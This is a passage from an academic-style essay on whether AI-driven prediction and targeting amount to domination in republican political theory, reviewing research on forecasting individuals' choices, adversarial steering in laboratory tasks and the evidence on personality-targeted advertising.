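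Such a system might then dominate riders alongside the company. An overseer on a plantation dominates the slaves even though the owner could sack him at any time, so having a superior who can intervene doesn't stop a subordinate from dominating others. But the owner's power is more fundamental, and so is the company's as long as it can switch the system off. Riders who want to be free of the software would have to gain control over the company. If the company lost the ability to switch the system off, Sparrow's problem would arise, even if the system were far less capable than a superintelligence.

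### Muggers, laws and customs

Other republicans trace domination to the social arrangements that give some people power over others. Gädeke (2020), in *Does a Mugger Dominate?*, imagines a mugger in a park who points a gun at you. Pettit says that the mugger dominates you, but it is hard to say when this begins. If the ability to interfere is enough, the mugger dominates everyone he has noticed within range, including a sunbather who hasn't seen the gun. But if domination begins only when he takes aim, it is no different from interference.

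Gädeke resolves this by distinguishing opportunistic from robust capacities to interfere. An opportunistic capacity depends on lucky circumstances, such as an empty park, and disappears when they change. A robust capacity lasts because laws or customs support it. In a sexist society that tolerates the mugging of women, the mugger dominates the women he has noticed, since nobody will hold him to account whatever the circumstances. He doesn't dominate the men, because the police would pursue him for robbing them. If society punished every mugging, he would still be dangerous to everyone, but he wouldn't dominate them.

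A thief and a ride-hailing company might both know that a rider's phone is at 4%. The thief, who has hacked the company and waits for stranded riders, has an opportunistic capacity, which ends when the police arrive. The company's power to charge the rider more is robust wherever the law lets it set fares as it likes and investors, programmers and drivers treat this as normal business. Gädeke calls people who support someone else's power in this way "peripheral agents". For power to count as domination, she also requires that it express a difference in standing between people. A single taxi fare hardly does that, but a tenant score that shuts someone out of housing might.

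Gädeke's most radical claim is that domination can exist without a particular dominator. A woman in the sexist society might avoid men and still live under customs that define her role and that she has no say in. Gädeke calls this systemic domination. Pettit accepts that such structures "facilitate" domination, but on his view nobody dominates the woman until a particular person or group has power over her. On Gädeke's account, the renter can be dominated even when ten different companies supply the scores. A run of unlucky refusals would not be enough, but if the housing market consistently treats people with certain payment records as bad risks and gives them no say in what counts as one, they have low standing whether or not a single company is behind it.

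Gädeke's theory implies that a mugger with a gun does not dominate the victim, though most people would say the victim is at the mugger's mercy. She replies that the mugger takes away the victim's free choice but not the victim's status as a free person, which the law upholds by pursuing the mugger. These are different losses, though Pettit could still call both domination. Her theory also barely applies to Sparrow's superintelligence, because she regards status as a practice among humans and so sets aside beings, such as a deity or an alien, that could overpower humans without any social support.

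### Infrastructure and habit

*A Republican Perspective on Digital Domination* (Hoeksema, 2025) combines the two approaches. Hoeksema argues that digital platforms have arbitrary power over their users both directly and indirectly, by shaping the social, economic and technological structures of online life. The paper draws on radical republicans such as Alex Gourevitch, who studies the nineteenth-century labour movement. Writers in that movement complained that workers without land or tools could leave any particular boss but had to find another one.

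One of Hoeksema's concerns is infrastructure. A platform becomes more useful as more people join it, so investors will fund years of losses in the hope that it will win most of the market. By then, other institutions depend on it too. During the Covid-19 pandemic, many European governments built their contact-tracing apps on technology from Apple and Google. A right to close one's account does little against this kind of power, because the person may still encounter the company at work, at school or in a public service.

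The other concern is that people may stop questioning what they are used to. The political theorist Michael Thompson uses "constitutive domination" for power that shapes people's values and expectations until they accept an arrangement as natural. People who have clicked "accept" on hundreds of privacy notices may do it without thinking, and may come to resent the notices more than the tracking. A renter who has always had a score may take it for granted and never ask who decided that it should count.

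This kind of domination is hard to distinguish from ordinary social learning, since everybody absorbs norms they did not choose. Thompson answers that in constitutive domination a select group shapes the norms in its own interest. But that reintroduces one or more agents, and anyone making the claim must then show that the companies shaped people's attitudes. Hoeksema discusses remedies for both approaches and does not need to choose between them. Having competitors to turn to could give users more power over a company, while cooperatives or publicly owned platforms would change who runs the infrastructure.

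### Small effects on many people

Benn and Lazar, in *What's Wrong with Automated Influence*, make the most detailed case for looking beyond single companies and single users. They define automated influence as the use of AI to collect and analyse people's data and then target them with interventions meant to shape their behaviour, as in online advertising, news feeds and recommendations. They examine three complaints an individual might make, about privacy, exploitation and manipulation. They set aside outright deception and other practices nearly everyone condemns, and find each complaint weaker than it first appears.

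The privacy complaint is that companies infer sensitive facts from harmless data, such as someone's sexuality from their music and browsing. Claire Benn and Seth Lazar reply that a person's usage data comes from both the person and the service, so the person has no automatic right to sole control of it. Drawing a justified conclusion from lawfully held data is not wrong in itself, though acting on the conclusion may be.

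Consent is the more serious problem. A company may be able to train an accurate model on data from only a fifth of its users. Once that many have agreed, the others gain almost nothing by refusing, because the model can make the same inferences about them from data they can't avoid sharing, such as their browser details and internet address. They can prevent this only by staying off the internet, which isn't practical for most people. Benn and Lazar conclude that clicking "agree" in these conditions does little to justify what companies do with the data.

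The exploitation complaint is that companies get rich from data people give away. But one person's data is nearly worthless, and free search and email seem a reasonable return for it. Benn and Lazar compare users to millions of people who each own one piece of a priceless jigsaw, with many copies of every piece. A collector who buys a full set and pays for the work of assembling it hasn't obviously cheated any seller. As a group, however, the users hold something very valuable, and they would surely demand more for it if they could bargain together. Because they can't, a few companies control what the paper, adapting Marx, calls the "means of prediction".

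Benn and Lazar understand the manipulation complaint as the claim that companies prey on people's emotions and biases. They note that advertisers have always done this, that targeted adverts are not much more effective on any one person than other adverts, and that usually only a minor purchase is at stake. They add that even a changed vote makes almost no difference to the voter, because one vote so rarely decides an election. They make an exception for people whose whole picture of the world has changed because of what algorithms showed them.

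Influence that is unlikely to change what any particular person does can still have a substantial effect on a whole population, which Benn and Lazar call "stochastic manipulation". Forecasts about individuals help to find the "persuadables", as distinct from people who have already made up their minds or whom an advert would only annoy.

In a hypothetical election with a million voters, party B would beat party A by 501,500 votes to 498,500 without targeted adverts. Party A's campaign sends tailored adverts to 400,000 of B's supporters, each of whom has a 0.5% chance of switching. About 2,000 of them switch, so A wins by about 500,500 to 499,500.

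Each recipient has a 0.5% chance of switching because of the adverts. The campaign needs a little over 1,500 people to switch, and if recipients decide independently, between 1,850 and 2,150 almost always will. It can therefore be nearly certain of winning without being able to name any voter it will win over. If the chance of switching were 0.3%, only about 1,200 people would switch and B would still win. Experiments would have to show whether real adverts persuade even this many people, and B could run a similar campaign.

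Benn and Lazar think the main wrong is that methods like party A's let a few people exercise so much power over whole populations. They don't think party A gravely wrongs any of the 400,000. They argue that trying to manipulate someone shows less disrespect the less likely it is to work. Otherwise, the 398,000 who ignored the adverts would have nearly as strong a complaint as someone whom a manipulator was almost sure to control, which is hard to believe.

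They add that the damage doesn't depend on the adverts working. People tend to think others are easier to influence than themselves, so citizens who suspect manipulation may stop taking their opponents' views seriously. The companies know how well their methods work but don't tell the public.

This reasoning applies to mass influence, but not to every use of predictions. The employer who moves union supporters to the late shift has a 95% chance of stopping each of them, and the renter whom forty agencies refuse bears the whole loss. These workers and the renter have strong individual complaints, even if an advert's effect is small.

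Benn and Lazar conclude that automated influence has produced a crisis of legitimacy. Private companies acquired this power through users' uncoordinated choices, so it could be legitimate only if users had consented to it. Their consent means little. It is not obvious who should hold this power instead. If the largest platforms enforce privacy rules against smaller firms, for example, they gain even more power. Benn and Lazar think giving governments the same access to people's digital lives would be even worse.

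Pettit's theory helps explain why stochastic manipulation is a problem for freedom, even though it may leave each voter's options open. The invented election would fail his tough-luck test, because B's supporters would have good reason to blame the campaign for their defeat. A platform that could tip close elections this way would weaken citizens' control of the state even in years when it chose not to interfere.

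## How accurately AI predicts what one person will do

The earlier examples of the employer, the ride-hailing company and the election campaign used invented levels of accuracy. Real systems' accuracy depends on what they predict. They are most accurate at predicting a person's next move in a repetitive task, or an answer to a survey question that resembles ones the person has already discussed. They are much less accurate in unfamiliar situations and for events years away.

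A raw accuracy percentage can mislead, so it helps to compare it with a baseline, such as the score from always guessing the most common answer. It also helps to compare it with a ceiling, the best score anyone could reach given that people are inconsistent and chance affects their lives.

### Choices in experiments

The broadest tests use psychology experiments. *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2025) describes Centaur, a version of Meta's language model Llama 3.1 70B with extra training on records of 160 experiments. The records cover 60,092 people making more than 10 million choices, such as which of two slot machines to play. The team trained Centaur on 90% of the participants and tested it on the other 10%.

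Centaur gives each option a probability before the person chooses. Its score is

−(log p₁ + log p₂ + … + log p_T) / T

where T is the number of choices and each p is the probability that it gave to the option the person then took. Lower is better, and giving even odds to two options every time would score 0.69. Centaur scored 0.44. Llama without the extra training scored 0.58, and the models that psychologists had designed for particular experiments scored 0.56. Converted back into probabilities, Centaur typically gave about 64% to what the person did, against 56% and 57% for the others. It beat the specialised models in all but one experiment, but it was rarely close to certain.

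Centaur's predictions also benefit from access to the person's earlier choices in the same session. Frankfurt's Black could likewise draw on the many times Jones had faced the same two options. Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues (2025), in *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind*, show how much this can help. In one task, the better of two options becomes the worse one halfway through, without warning. A crude model that expects people to repeat their last choice predicts most rounds correctly and misses only the switch. But when the model plays the game itself, it tends to keep choosing the same option after the odds have changed.

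Centaur had a milder form of this problem. It predicted the next choice well, but when it played alone it adapted weakly to the change, and in some runs not at all. On another task, which tests how people explore unfamiliar options, Binz and colleagues report that Centaur played much as people do, while Namazova and colleagues found that it played substantially differently. A company can tolerate such a flaw if it only wants to predict the next click. The flaw matters more if the company wants to know how customers would react to something new, because it then has no record of their choices after the change.

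Recent results suggest that prediction in familiar experiments is close to its limit. In *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour*, Oh and Gobet (2026) trained 14 models of widely varying size on Centaur's data. Models with about a hundredth of Centaur's parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) could match it on new participants. Eight comparable models scored within 0.028 of one another, and data from more participants of the same kind would have added little. Oh and Gobet suggest that such models can estimate a "noise ceiling", the point at which the only remaining error comes from people's own inconsistency, though they acknowledge that the training method could be causing the limit. On 18 unfamiliar experiments, the same eight models' scores differed by up to 0.244, and larger models did clearly better.

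Telling a language model more about a person seems to improve its predictions surprisingly little. In *Post-training makes large language models less human-like*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2026) assembled a collection of experiments with 208,021 participants. They told language models each participant's age, gender, nationality and education, along with any available diagnoses and questionnaire results. This changed predictions of that person's choices by at most 0.02 standard deviations, sometimes for the worse. They also found that training a raw language model to be a helpful assistant makes it worse at predicting people, and that this gap is widening in newer models even as the raw models improve.

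### Survey answers and digital twins

In this research, a digital twin is a language model that receives information about a real person and answers questions as that person would. *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024) simulated 1,052 American adults. An AI interviewer spoke with each of them for about two hours about their life and their views on social issues, and they also completed surveys. The latest version of the study uses Claude Opus 5.5 for the main simulations. The team tested the simulations on questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running American survey of attitudes, and withheld the person's answer to each one. Participants answered the same questions again two weeks later.

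| Source of the answer | Share matching the person's first answer |
|---|---|
| Random guessing | 35% |
| The most common answer, for everyone | 59.3% |
| Simulation from demographic facts | 60.4% |
| Simulation from the interview | 69.4% |
| Simulation from interview and surveys | 72.8% |
| Smaller model also trained on other participants' answers | 75.2% |
| The same person two weeks later | 79.5% |

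Researchers often divide a simulation's accuracy by people's own consistency, so that 100% means that it matches a person as well as they match themselves. By that measure the simulation from interview and surveys scores 72.8/79.5, or about 92%. But giving everyone the most common answer would score 75%, without any knowledge of the individual. It is more informative to ask how much of the distance between those two benchmarks the simulation covers:

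(72.8 − 59.3) / (79.5 − 59.3) ≈ 0.67

The simulation covers about two-thirds of the distance, while demographic facts alone cover about a twentieth. Part of the simulation's success comes from what people had already disclosed. In their interviews, people directly answered about one question in ten and gave grounds for inferring the answer to about four in ten. For example, a full-time student probably has no supervisor at work.

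When money was at stake, the simulations predicted people's choices about as well as guessing the average choice for everyone. Participants played five economic games, such as deciding how much of a sum to share with another player. On a scale from 0 to 1, the simulations were off by 0.27 to 0.29 on average, and guessing the average was off by 0.28. People's own second attempts differed from their first by 0.21. The simulated players' choices were closer than real people's to the ones that earned the most money.

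In a harder test, *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) invited people who had already answered more than 500 questions about their personality, reasoning and preferences to take part in 19 new studies. The studies measured 164 outcomes, such as whether people would share an article or apply for a job. They scored the accuracy of each answer as one minus the gap between the digital twin's answer and the person's, with the gap expressed as a fraction of the answer scale.

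Twins given full information, including hundreds of a person's answers, had an accuracy of 0.748. Twins with only 14 demographic facts scored 0.746, a language model with no personal information scored 0.734, and random answers scored 0.629. The hundreds of extra answers therefore added almost nothing to accuracy, but they did improve the ranking of people. The correlation between twins' and people's answers, which measures whether people who score high in reality also score high in the simulation, rose from 0.145 with demographic facts to 0.197 with full information. That is still weak, as the twins account for only about 4% of the variation in people's answers (0.197 squared).

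The team explains how ranking can improve while accuracy stays the same. Suppose two people with similar backgrounds rate their lack of control over life at 2 and 4 out of 7. A demographic model might predict 3 for both, while full twins might predict 3 and 5. All four predictions are one point off, but only the full twins put the two people in the right order. That may be enough for a company that only needs to decide which customers to approach first, but a judge deciding about one defendant also needs the predicted level to be right.

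The twins made systematic errors. Their answers varied less than people's on 154 of the 164 outcomes, and were better informed and more rational than those of the people they imitated. The twins were more accurate for people with higher incomes, more education and moderate politics. They showed a well-known bias towards default options in a classic experiment but not in a new one, probably because the language model's training data included the classic result.

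Park and colleagues probably got better results partly because they asked easier questions. After a long conversation about someone's life, it is easier to predict their attitudes than their response to an unfamiliar situation. A newer language model may also have helped, although Peng and colleagues tried several alternatives, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, and never got a correlation above 0.232.

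Changes of mind are especially hard to simulate. In *Can LLMs Emulate Human Belief Dynamics?*, Proma, Druckman and colleagues (2026) gave 12 language models the demographic details and personality scores of 341 people. These people had rated political statements, seen other people's ratings and had a chance to revise their own. The best model's initial ratings had a correlation of 0.31 with those of the people it simulated. All 12 models' revisions tracked people's only weakly, and 11 of the models moved towards the group more than people did. A model that overestimates how readily people conform would be a poor guide to whom an advert could persuade.

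### Events in a person's life

Predicting what happens to someone over several years is harder still. The review *Predictability of Complex Systems* (2025) describes the Fragile Families Challenge, in which 160 research teams tried to predict six outcomes for 15-year-olds from data about their first nine years. The data came from a study that followed more than 4,000 American families. The best entries only modestly outperformed a simple formula with four variables chosen by an expert.

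To check whether the Challenge had picked unusually unpredictable outcomes, Cantrell, Anchuri and colleagues (2026), in *Machine Learning Models Trained on a Longitudinal Survey Dataset Poorly Predict Hundreds*, predicted 484 outcomes from the same study, including school suspensions, health and household income. They trained up to 15,160 models for each outcome and measured accuracy with R², which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for predictions no better than giving everyone the average. Most outcomes were not very predictable. Even for the most predictable ones, this elaborate procedure usually did little better than an extremely simple one.

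A few thousand families is a small sample for machine learning, and richer records might allow better predictions. Savcisens, Eliassi-Rad and colleagues (2023), in *Using Sequences of Life-events to Predict Human Lives*, used Danish registers that record the jobs, income, addresses and medical visits of about six million people day by day. Their system, life2vec, treats each event as a sentence and a life as a text. From records for 2008 to 2015, it predicted which people aged 30 to 55 would die in the following four years. It beat the alternatives by 11%, scoring 0.41 on a version of the Matthews correlation coefficient, where 0 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A system that correctly classified about 70% of both those who died and those who survived would get the same score if the two groups were the same size.

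A Dutch contest has since tested whether such methods and data give accurate forecasts of another important event. Sivak, Cantrell and colleagues (2026), in *Births are difficult to predict*, report the attempts of 147 researchers to predict who among Dutch residents aged 18 to 45 would have a child between 2021 and 2023. One set of entries used a detailed survey of 1,382 people, and the other used government registers of about six million. The contest scored entries by F1, which combines precision with the hit rate:

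F1 = 2 × precision × hit rate / (precision + hit rate)

The best register model scored 0.59. It found 64% of the people who had a child, and 55% of the people it flagged had one. The best survey model scored 0.76. It found 66% of the people who had a child, and 91% of the people it flagged had one. A formula that used only basic facts such as age, partnership and existing children scored 0.19 on the registers and 0.25 on the survey. A version of life2vec and a fine-tuned language model both scored 0.57, slightly below an older method that combines many decision trees.

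Other work is more favourable to language models. *LifeSentence* (2026) describes one that learned from the life histories of about 65,000 people and outperformed traditional models across 18 prediction tasks. This is progress, given that the dataset was about 15 times smaller than life2vec's, but a model can outperform older methods and still predict individuals inaccurately.

A moderately accurate forecast can still do great harm. Suppose an employer illegally uses a forecast as accurate as the Dutch register model to avoid hiring people who will soon have children, and 150 of its 1,000 applicants will have a child within three years. The employer would reject about 175 people, of whom 96 would have had a child and 79 would not. It would miss the other 54 future parents, but they would make up under 7% of the people it hired, compared with 15% of applicants. Every applicant's chance of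 being hired would depend on whether the employer chose to use the forecast.

### Why groups are easier to predict than individuals

*Using AI to Simulate the Behaviour of European Populations* (2026) describes a system that predicts how groups answer opinion surveys, without using interviews or individual records. It correctly predicted the direction of differences between groups 84.3% of the time, compared with 76.8% for a statistical model that used demographic facts. On average, about 6% of the predicted answers would have had to change for their distribution to match the real one.

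Such a system can predict a group accurately but its members poorly, because individual errors cancel out. Imagine 10,000 people who look identical in the data, each with a 60% chance of supporting a new tax. The best forecast for the group is 6,000 supporters, and the true number will usually be between 5,900 and 6,100. The best forecast for each person is that they will support the tax, which will be wrong about 40% of the time. The campaign in the invented election could be almost certain of winning without knowing which voters it would persuade.

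A model that gives everyone an average answer looks accurate on group averages but misses the differences between people. Peng and colleagues' digital twins did roughly this. Conversely, Park and colleagues warn that a simulation can predict individuals well but misrepresent the population by exaggerating the correlations between people's attitudes.

An insurer can rely on a group average to set premiums for thousands of drivers because errors about individual drivers cancel out, but they don't cancel out when a police officer visits one particular resident because of a forecast.

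### Why some outcomes may stay unpredictable

Statisticians split the average squared error of a forecast into two parts. If Y is the outcome, X the recorded features and f(X) the forecast, then

average error = E[Var(Y | X)] + E[(f(X) − E[Y | X])²]

Part of a model's prediction error comes from differences among people with the same recorded features. The rest comes from the model falling short of the best forecast those features allow. Better algorithms and records of more people reduce only this second part. The first shrinks only when new features that improve the prediction are recorded.

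In *The origins of unpredictability in life trajectory prediction tasks* (2023), Lundberg, Brown-Weinstock and colleagues broke prediction error into components and held long interviews with 40 families from the study behind the Fragile Families Challenge. They concluded that many life outcomes will probably stay unpredictable even with complex algorithms and large datasets.

In a Dutch contest to predict who would have a child, the best model using register data improved little after its first 100,000 people. The five best such models all missed the same 21% of those who had a child, so the registers evidently lacked something important. In the survey data, a question about whether and when people intended to have children scored 0.64 on its own, and accuracy dropped substantially when the researchers removed it. These intentions were the most useful information. People could choose not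 to disclose them, though a shop might guess them from a purchase of folic acid.

Sivak and colleagues also simulated the role of chance in conception, miscarriage and contraceptive failure to estimate the highest score a model could reach. Even a model with all the other relevant information in the simulation would score only about 0.86 to 0.94 on the survey sample. The best real entry scored 0.76, so forecasts could improve but not become perfect.

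On Carter's measure of freedom, this unpredictability gives people some protection, but on Pettit's it gives them little.

### Predicting a choice and changing it

A campaign's forecast might say that one voter is 90% likely to back candidate A and another 50% likely. Suppose an advert has no effect on the first and raises the second's probability to 53%. The effect of the advert on people with features x is

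τ(x) = P(Y = 1 | x, advert) − P(Y = 1 | x, no advert)

which is zero for the first voter and 0.03 for the second. If the campaign showed the advert to 10,000 voters of each type, it would gain nothing from the first group and about 300 votes from the second. Yet its forecasts would be right about 90% of the first group and only half of the second. In this example, the campaign knows most about the voters it can influence least.

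A forecast alone doesn't show how easily someone can be influenced. Someone who is 90% likely to back A might be easy to put off, while someone at 50% might ignore every advert. An advert's effect is also harder to measure than a forecast's accuracy. Researchers can check a forecast by waiting to see what the person does, but they can't observe the same person both with and without the advert. They have to show it to a random half of a large group and compare the halves. By a standard rule of thumb, reliably detecting a three-point shift takes about 4,400 people in each half, and the result is an average that doesn't show which individuals changed their minds.

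AI simulations might offer a quicker way to estimate experimental effects. Park and colleagues ran five published experiments on both their participants and AI simulations of them. The simulations were good at telling larger effects from smaller ones, with a correlation of 0.92 for those that used interviews and surveys. But they exaggerated the effects, by a median factor of 4.9 when they used interviews and surveys and 8.2 when they used only demographic facts. In one experiment, the participants showed no clear effect, but some simulations produced a significant effect in one direction and another produced one in the opposite direction. Five experiments are too few to establish how reliable such simulations are.

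Many forms of control don't require changing anyone's mind. An employer who wants to keep workers away from a union meeting only needs to know who plans to go, and can then assign them the late shift. Accurate prediction gives that employer power directly. An advertiser who wants to persuade someone needs to know how much an ad would change that person's opinion (the treatment effect), and a good forecast of their present opinion is little help. A ride-hailing company falls between these two cases, since it needs to know how each rider would respond to a higher fare but can learn this from riders who have faced high fares before.

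### Steering choices in the laboratory

A model that predicts how people react to each event can help someone arrange events to get the behaviour they want from people. Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan (2020) tested this in *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making*. They trained a neural network to predict people's choices in a simple task, then trained a second program, the "adversary", to steer that network towards a target. Finally, they tested the adversary on real people.

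In the first task, 157 people repeatedly chose between two squares, and some choices earned a smiley face worth one cent. Before each choice, the adversary decided which squares would pay, but it had to allocate exactly 25 rewards to each square. People nevertheless chose the target square 70% of the time, compared with the 50% expected if they had no preference. The adversary tended to place rewards on the target when the network predicted that the person would choose it, and on the other square when the person was unlikely to choose that one.

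The adversary required only people's choices so far, a model of how people learn, and control over the rewards. It didn't require anyone's identity. It steered the network to the target 76.4% of the time, but its advantage was smaller with people. An adversary trained against an inaccurate simulation of people would learn strategies that work only on the simulation, so Centaur's difficulty adapting to change would matter here too.

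The second task required people to press a key when they saw a common shape and hold back when they saw a rare one. The adversary raised the average number of mistakes from 9.5 to 11.7 by choosing when the rare shapes appeared, without any information about how the particular person was responding.

The third was a game of trust over ten rounds. In each round a person could invest up to 20 units, worth one cent each, with the adversary. The researchers tripled the investment, and the adversary decided how much to give back. One version of the adversary aimed to earn as much as possible. It repaid generously at first to win people's trust, then sharply cut its repayments. Another version aimed to leave both sides with equal earnings, and it narrowed the gap between them. Both versions used the same predictive model, and the participants had no say in which one they faced. A republican would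 therefore see even the fair version as a kind master, though it had power over at most $6.

These were short tasks with small stakes, and the adversary controlled every reward, which few companies do. The closest commercial equivalents are businesses that control everything a customer sees each time they make the same kind of choice. A ride-hailing company, for example, sets each fare and discount in its app and can record how the rider responds.

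Another team later applied a similar method to AI advice. They modelled how people weigh a system's recommendation and the explanation that comes with it, then altered the explanations to push people towards particular decisions. This worked, and people often noticed nothing wrong. On Pettit's account, an explanation that misstates why a system recommended something is interference, because it misrepresents the person's options. The squares experiment is harder to classify, because the adversary always paid the rewards it had assigned but arranged them so that two equally generous squares looked unequal.

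## What targeting by personality achieves

Unlike the laboratory adversary, advertisers rarely control people's rewards, so they tailor the message instead. Psychographic targeting means choosing or wording messages to fit a person's inferred personality traits. It works only if an advertiser can infer a stranger's personality from data, and if a message that fits that personality changes the person's behaviour more than another message would. Researchers have better evidence for the inference than for the change in behaviour.

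Most of this research uses the Big Five model, which scores people by questionnaire on openness to experience, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism.

### Inferring traits from Facebook Likes

Kosinski, Stillwell and Graepel (2013), in *Private traits and attributes are predictable from digital records of human behavior*, studied 58,466 American volunteers who had taken tests through a Facebook app and shared their Likes (the pages, bands and jokes they had clicked to endorse). The team recorded which of 55,814 Likes each person had, compressed this data into 100 components, and fitted a simple formula to predict each trait from the components. They then tested the formula on people whose data they had not used to fit it.

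The predicted scores correlated with the volunteers' questionnaire scores at 0.43 for openness, 0.40 for extraversion, and 0.30 or less for the other three traits. When people took the same openness test twice, their two scores correlated at only 0.50, so for this trait the Likes were almost as informative as the test. For the other traits, the Likes were about half as reliable as the test.

*Computer-based personality judgments are more accurate than those made by humans* (2015) used a longer questionnaire and 86,220 volunteers. Its model's predictions correlated with people's own scores at 0.56, compared with 0.49 for their Facebook friends' judgments. According to the University of Cambridge, the model needed ten Likes to be more accurate than a work colleague, 70 for a friend, 150 for a parent or sibling and 300 for a spouse. These results are less impressive than they sound because the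 model only had to match how people rate themselves on a questionnaire. A husband may know how his wife would react to losing her job but guess badly how talkative she would call herself.

Suppose a company uses these scores to sort people into those more and those less extraverted than the typical person. If both sets of scores follow a bell curve and correlate at r, the share of people it places on the correct side of the middle is

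1/2 + arcsin(r)/π

| Source of the estimate | Correlation | Share of the variation explained | People on the correct side |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coin toss | 0 | 0% | 50% |
| Extraversion from Likes, 2013 | 0.40 | 16% | 63% |
| Facebook friends, 2015 | 0.49 | 24% | 66% |
| Likes, 2015 | 0.56 | 31% | 69% |

A company using the 2013 model would therefore put more than a third of its customers in the wrong group.

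Kosinski and colleagues predicted some sensitive facts more accurately than they predicted personality. Their AUC was 0.95 for telling Black from white Americans, 0.88 for telling gay from straight men, and 0.85 for telling Democrats from Republicans. AUC measures how well a model ranks people, so an AUC of 0.88 doesn't mean the model is right about 88% of men. In the sample, 4.3% of men had profiles that said they were interested only in men. A model that flags 80% of gay men and 20% of straight men as gay has an AUC of about 0.88. Among 10,000 men with the same proportion as the sample, it would flag 344 of the 430 gay men and 1,914 of the 9,570 straight men, so only about 15% of the men it flagged would be gay.

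The team warned that such predictions, even when wrong, could threaten someone's well-being, freedom or even life. Avoiding explicit Likes offers little protection, because fewer than 5% of the gay users had liked an explicitly gay page. The model relied instead on popular Likes that reveal little individually, such as Britney Spears.

### Matched adverts for make-up and puzzles

*Psychological Targeting as an Effective Approach to Digital Mass Persuasion* (Matz, Kosinski and colleagues, 2017) is the best-known test of whether fitting adverts to personality changes behaviour. Facebook let advertisers target people by their Likes but not by personality, so the researchers listed ten Likes typical of each extreme of a trait. For example, they treated liking "Stargate" as a sign of introversion and liking "Making People Laugh" as a sign of extraversion.

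In the first experiment, a British beauty retailer's adverts reached about 3.1 million women over seven days. The team showed adverts in an introverted style and adverts in an extraverted style to both introverted and extraverted audiences. The second experiment used the same design for a crossword app, with adverts for people high or low in openness. The third promoted a puzzle game to an audience that was already fairly introverted, and compared the company's usual action-packed advert with one that began "Phew! Hard day?"

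| Product | Sales or installs per 100,000 people, matched advert | Comparison advert | Relative gain | People reached per extra sale or install |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Make-up | 15 | 10 (mismatched) | 54% | about 19,000 |
| Crossword app | 661 | 507 (mismatched) | 30% | about 650 |
| Puzzle game | 374 | 324 (usual advert) | 15% | about 2,000 |

The 54% gain was small in absolute terms, with 238 purchases among the 1.58 million women shown a matching advert and 152 among the 1.55 million shown a mismatched one. It still mattered to the retailer, because the team's cost figures imply that each sale cost about £8 in advertising with matching adverts and nearly £13 with mismatched ones.

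The first two experiments measured how much better a matching advert did than one written for the opposite personality. Neither included a neutral advert, and a matching advert's advantage over a good general one could well be smaller. In the crossword experiment, the gain came entirely from people low in openness. Those high in openness installed the app slightly more often after the mismatched advert, though the difference could easily be due to chance.

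Matz and colleagues call their results a conservative estimate because they judged each person by a single Like, and a full history would reveal more. But they deliberately compared people at the extremes of each trait, and most people are closer to the middle.

### Who saw which advert

An advertiser on Facebook chooses an audience and an advert, and Facebook's software then decides which members of that audience see it. Eckles, Gordon and Johnson (2018), in *Field studies of psychologically targeted ads face threats to internal validity*, argued that the experiments therefore could not establish cause and effect. Suppose some "Stargate" fans often buy make-up online. If the software showed the quiet advert mostly to them and the lively advert mostly to other fans, the quiet advert would sell more even if its wording made no difference.

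The crossword experiment did not assign people to adverts at random, so those who saw the matching advert may have differed from those who saw the mismatched one in ways that affected the results. In the low-openness audience, the matching advert reached 18,210 people and the mismatched one reached 8,926, whereas a coin toss for each person would have produced groups of similar size. The unequal sizes don't prove that the groups differed in ways that mattered, because reach also depends on the price of advertising space.

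The make-up results are also odd because matched and mismatched adverts drew clicks from the same share of viewers, about 0.33%, but matched adverts led to 4.6 purchases per 100 clicks and mismatched ones to 3.0. The matched adverts might have attracted more serious shoppers because their message fitted, or because the delivery software looks for likely buyers.

In *Reply to Eckles et al*, Matz's team agreed that such software can threaten field experiments but thought it highly unlikely to explain their results. The make-up experiment gives them some support, because the quiet adverts sold more to the introverted audience and the lively ones sold more to the extraverted audience. Software that found better customers for one set of adverts would have raised that set's sales in both audiences. To produce the same pattern as matching, it would have had to find better customers for each set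 in the audience matched to it. That is possible, because software that learns from early buyers will look for similar people, and the two styles may attract different early buyers.

The critics have shown that the size of the effect is uncertain, but not that it is zero. Another group, Sharp and others, went further and argued that the data refute psychological targeting. Matz, Kosinski and colleagues rejected that argument in *Reply to Sharp et al* (2018). Researchers now call the underlying problem divergent delivery, and they were still working on it in 2025 (*Characterizing and Minimizing Divergent Delivery in Meta Advertising Experiments*).

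### What Cambridge Analytica sold

Cambridge Analytica was a political consultancy that worked on Donald Trump's 2016 presidential campaign. *The persuasive effects of political microtargeting* (Simchon, Edwards and Lewandowsky, 2024) reports that the firm's chief executive, Alexander Nix, promoted its supposed success at moving voters from one candidate to another by exploiting their psychological vulnerabilities. The firm got data from the researcher Alex Kogan, as van der Linden recounts in *Weapons of Mass Persuasion*. Its pitch resembled Kosinski's research, but he never worked for the firm, according to the Stanford Graduate School of Business.

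The firm closed in 2018 after several countries opened investigations. A British parliamentary committee later concluded that relentless targeting that plays on people's fears and prejudices is "more invasive than obviously false information" and contributes to a crisis of democracy. That judgment was about the practice and doesn't establish that the firm changed anyone's vote. Simchon and colleagues say the firm's real impact is hard to determine and its early claims were most likely exaggerated. Matz and colleagues had earlier mentioned press reports that a 2016 presidential campaign used psychological profiles to keep people from voting, but called their truth uncertain.

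A rough calculation shows why Nix's claims were implausible. In the invented election described earlier, party A sent adverts to 400,000 of its opponent's supporters and needed a little over 1,500 of them to switch. If matching adverts to personality had added as many votes per person reached as it added make-up sales, party A would have won over about 20 people. At the crossword app's rate it would have won over about 620, and at the puzzle game's rate about 200. These figures are only a guide, because voting differs from buying and a campaign can show people many adverts. But installing a free or cheap app is surely easier than changing sides in an election.

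### Messages written by language models

Matz's team had to write its adverts by hand, which limited how many personalities it could address. Language models remove that limit. Simchon and colleagues first tested ten real political adverts that had appeared on Facebook in Britain. They then had GPT-3 and ChatGPT rewrite a larger collection of adverts, producing one version of each for readers high in openness and one for readers low in it. They tested the ten pairs from each model whose versions differed most. Participants rated how persuasive they found each advert on a scale from 1 to 5, then took a personality test.

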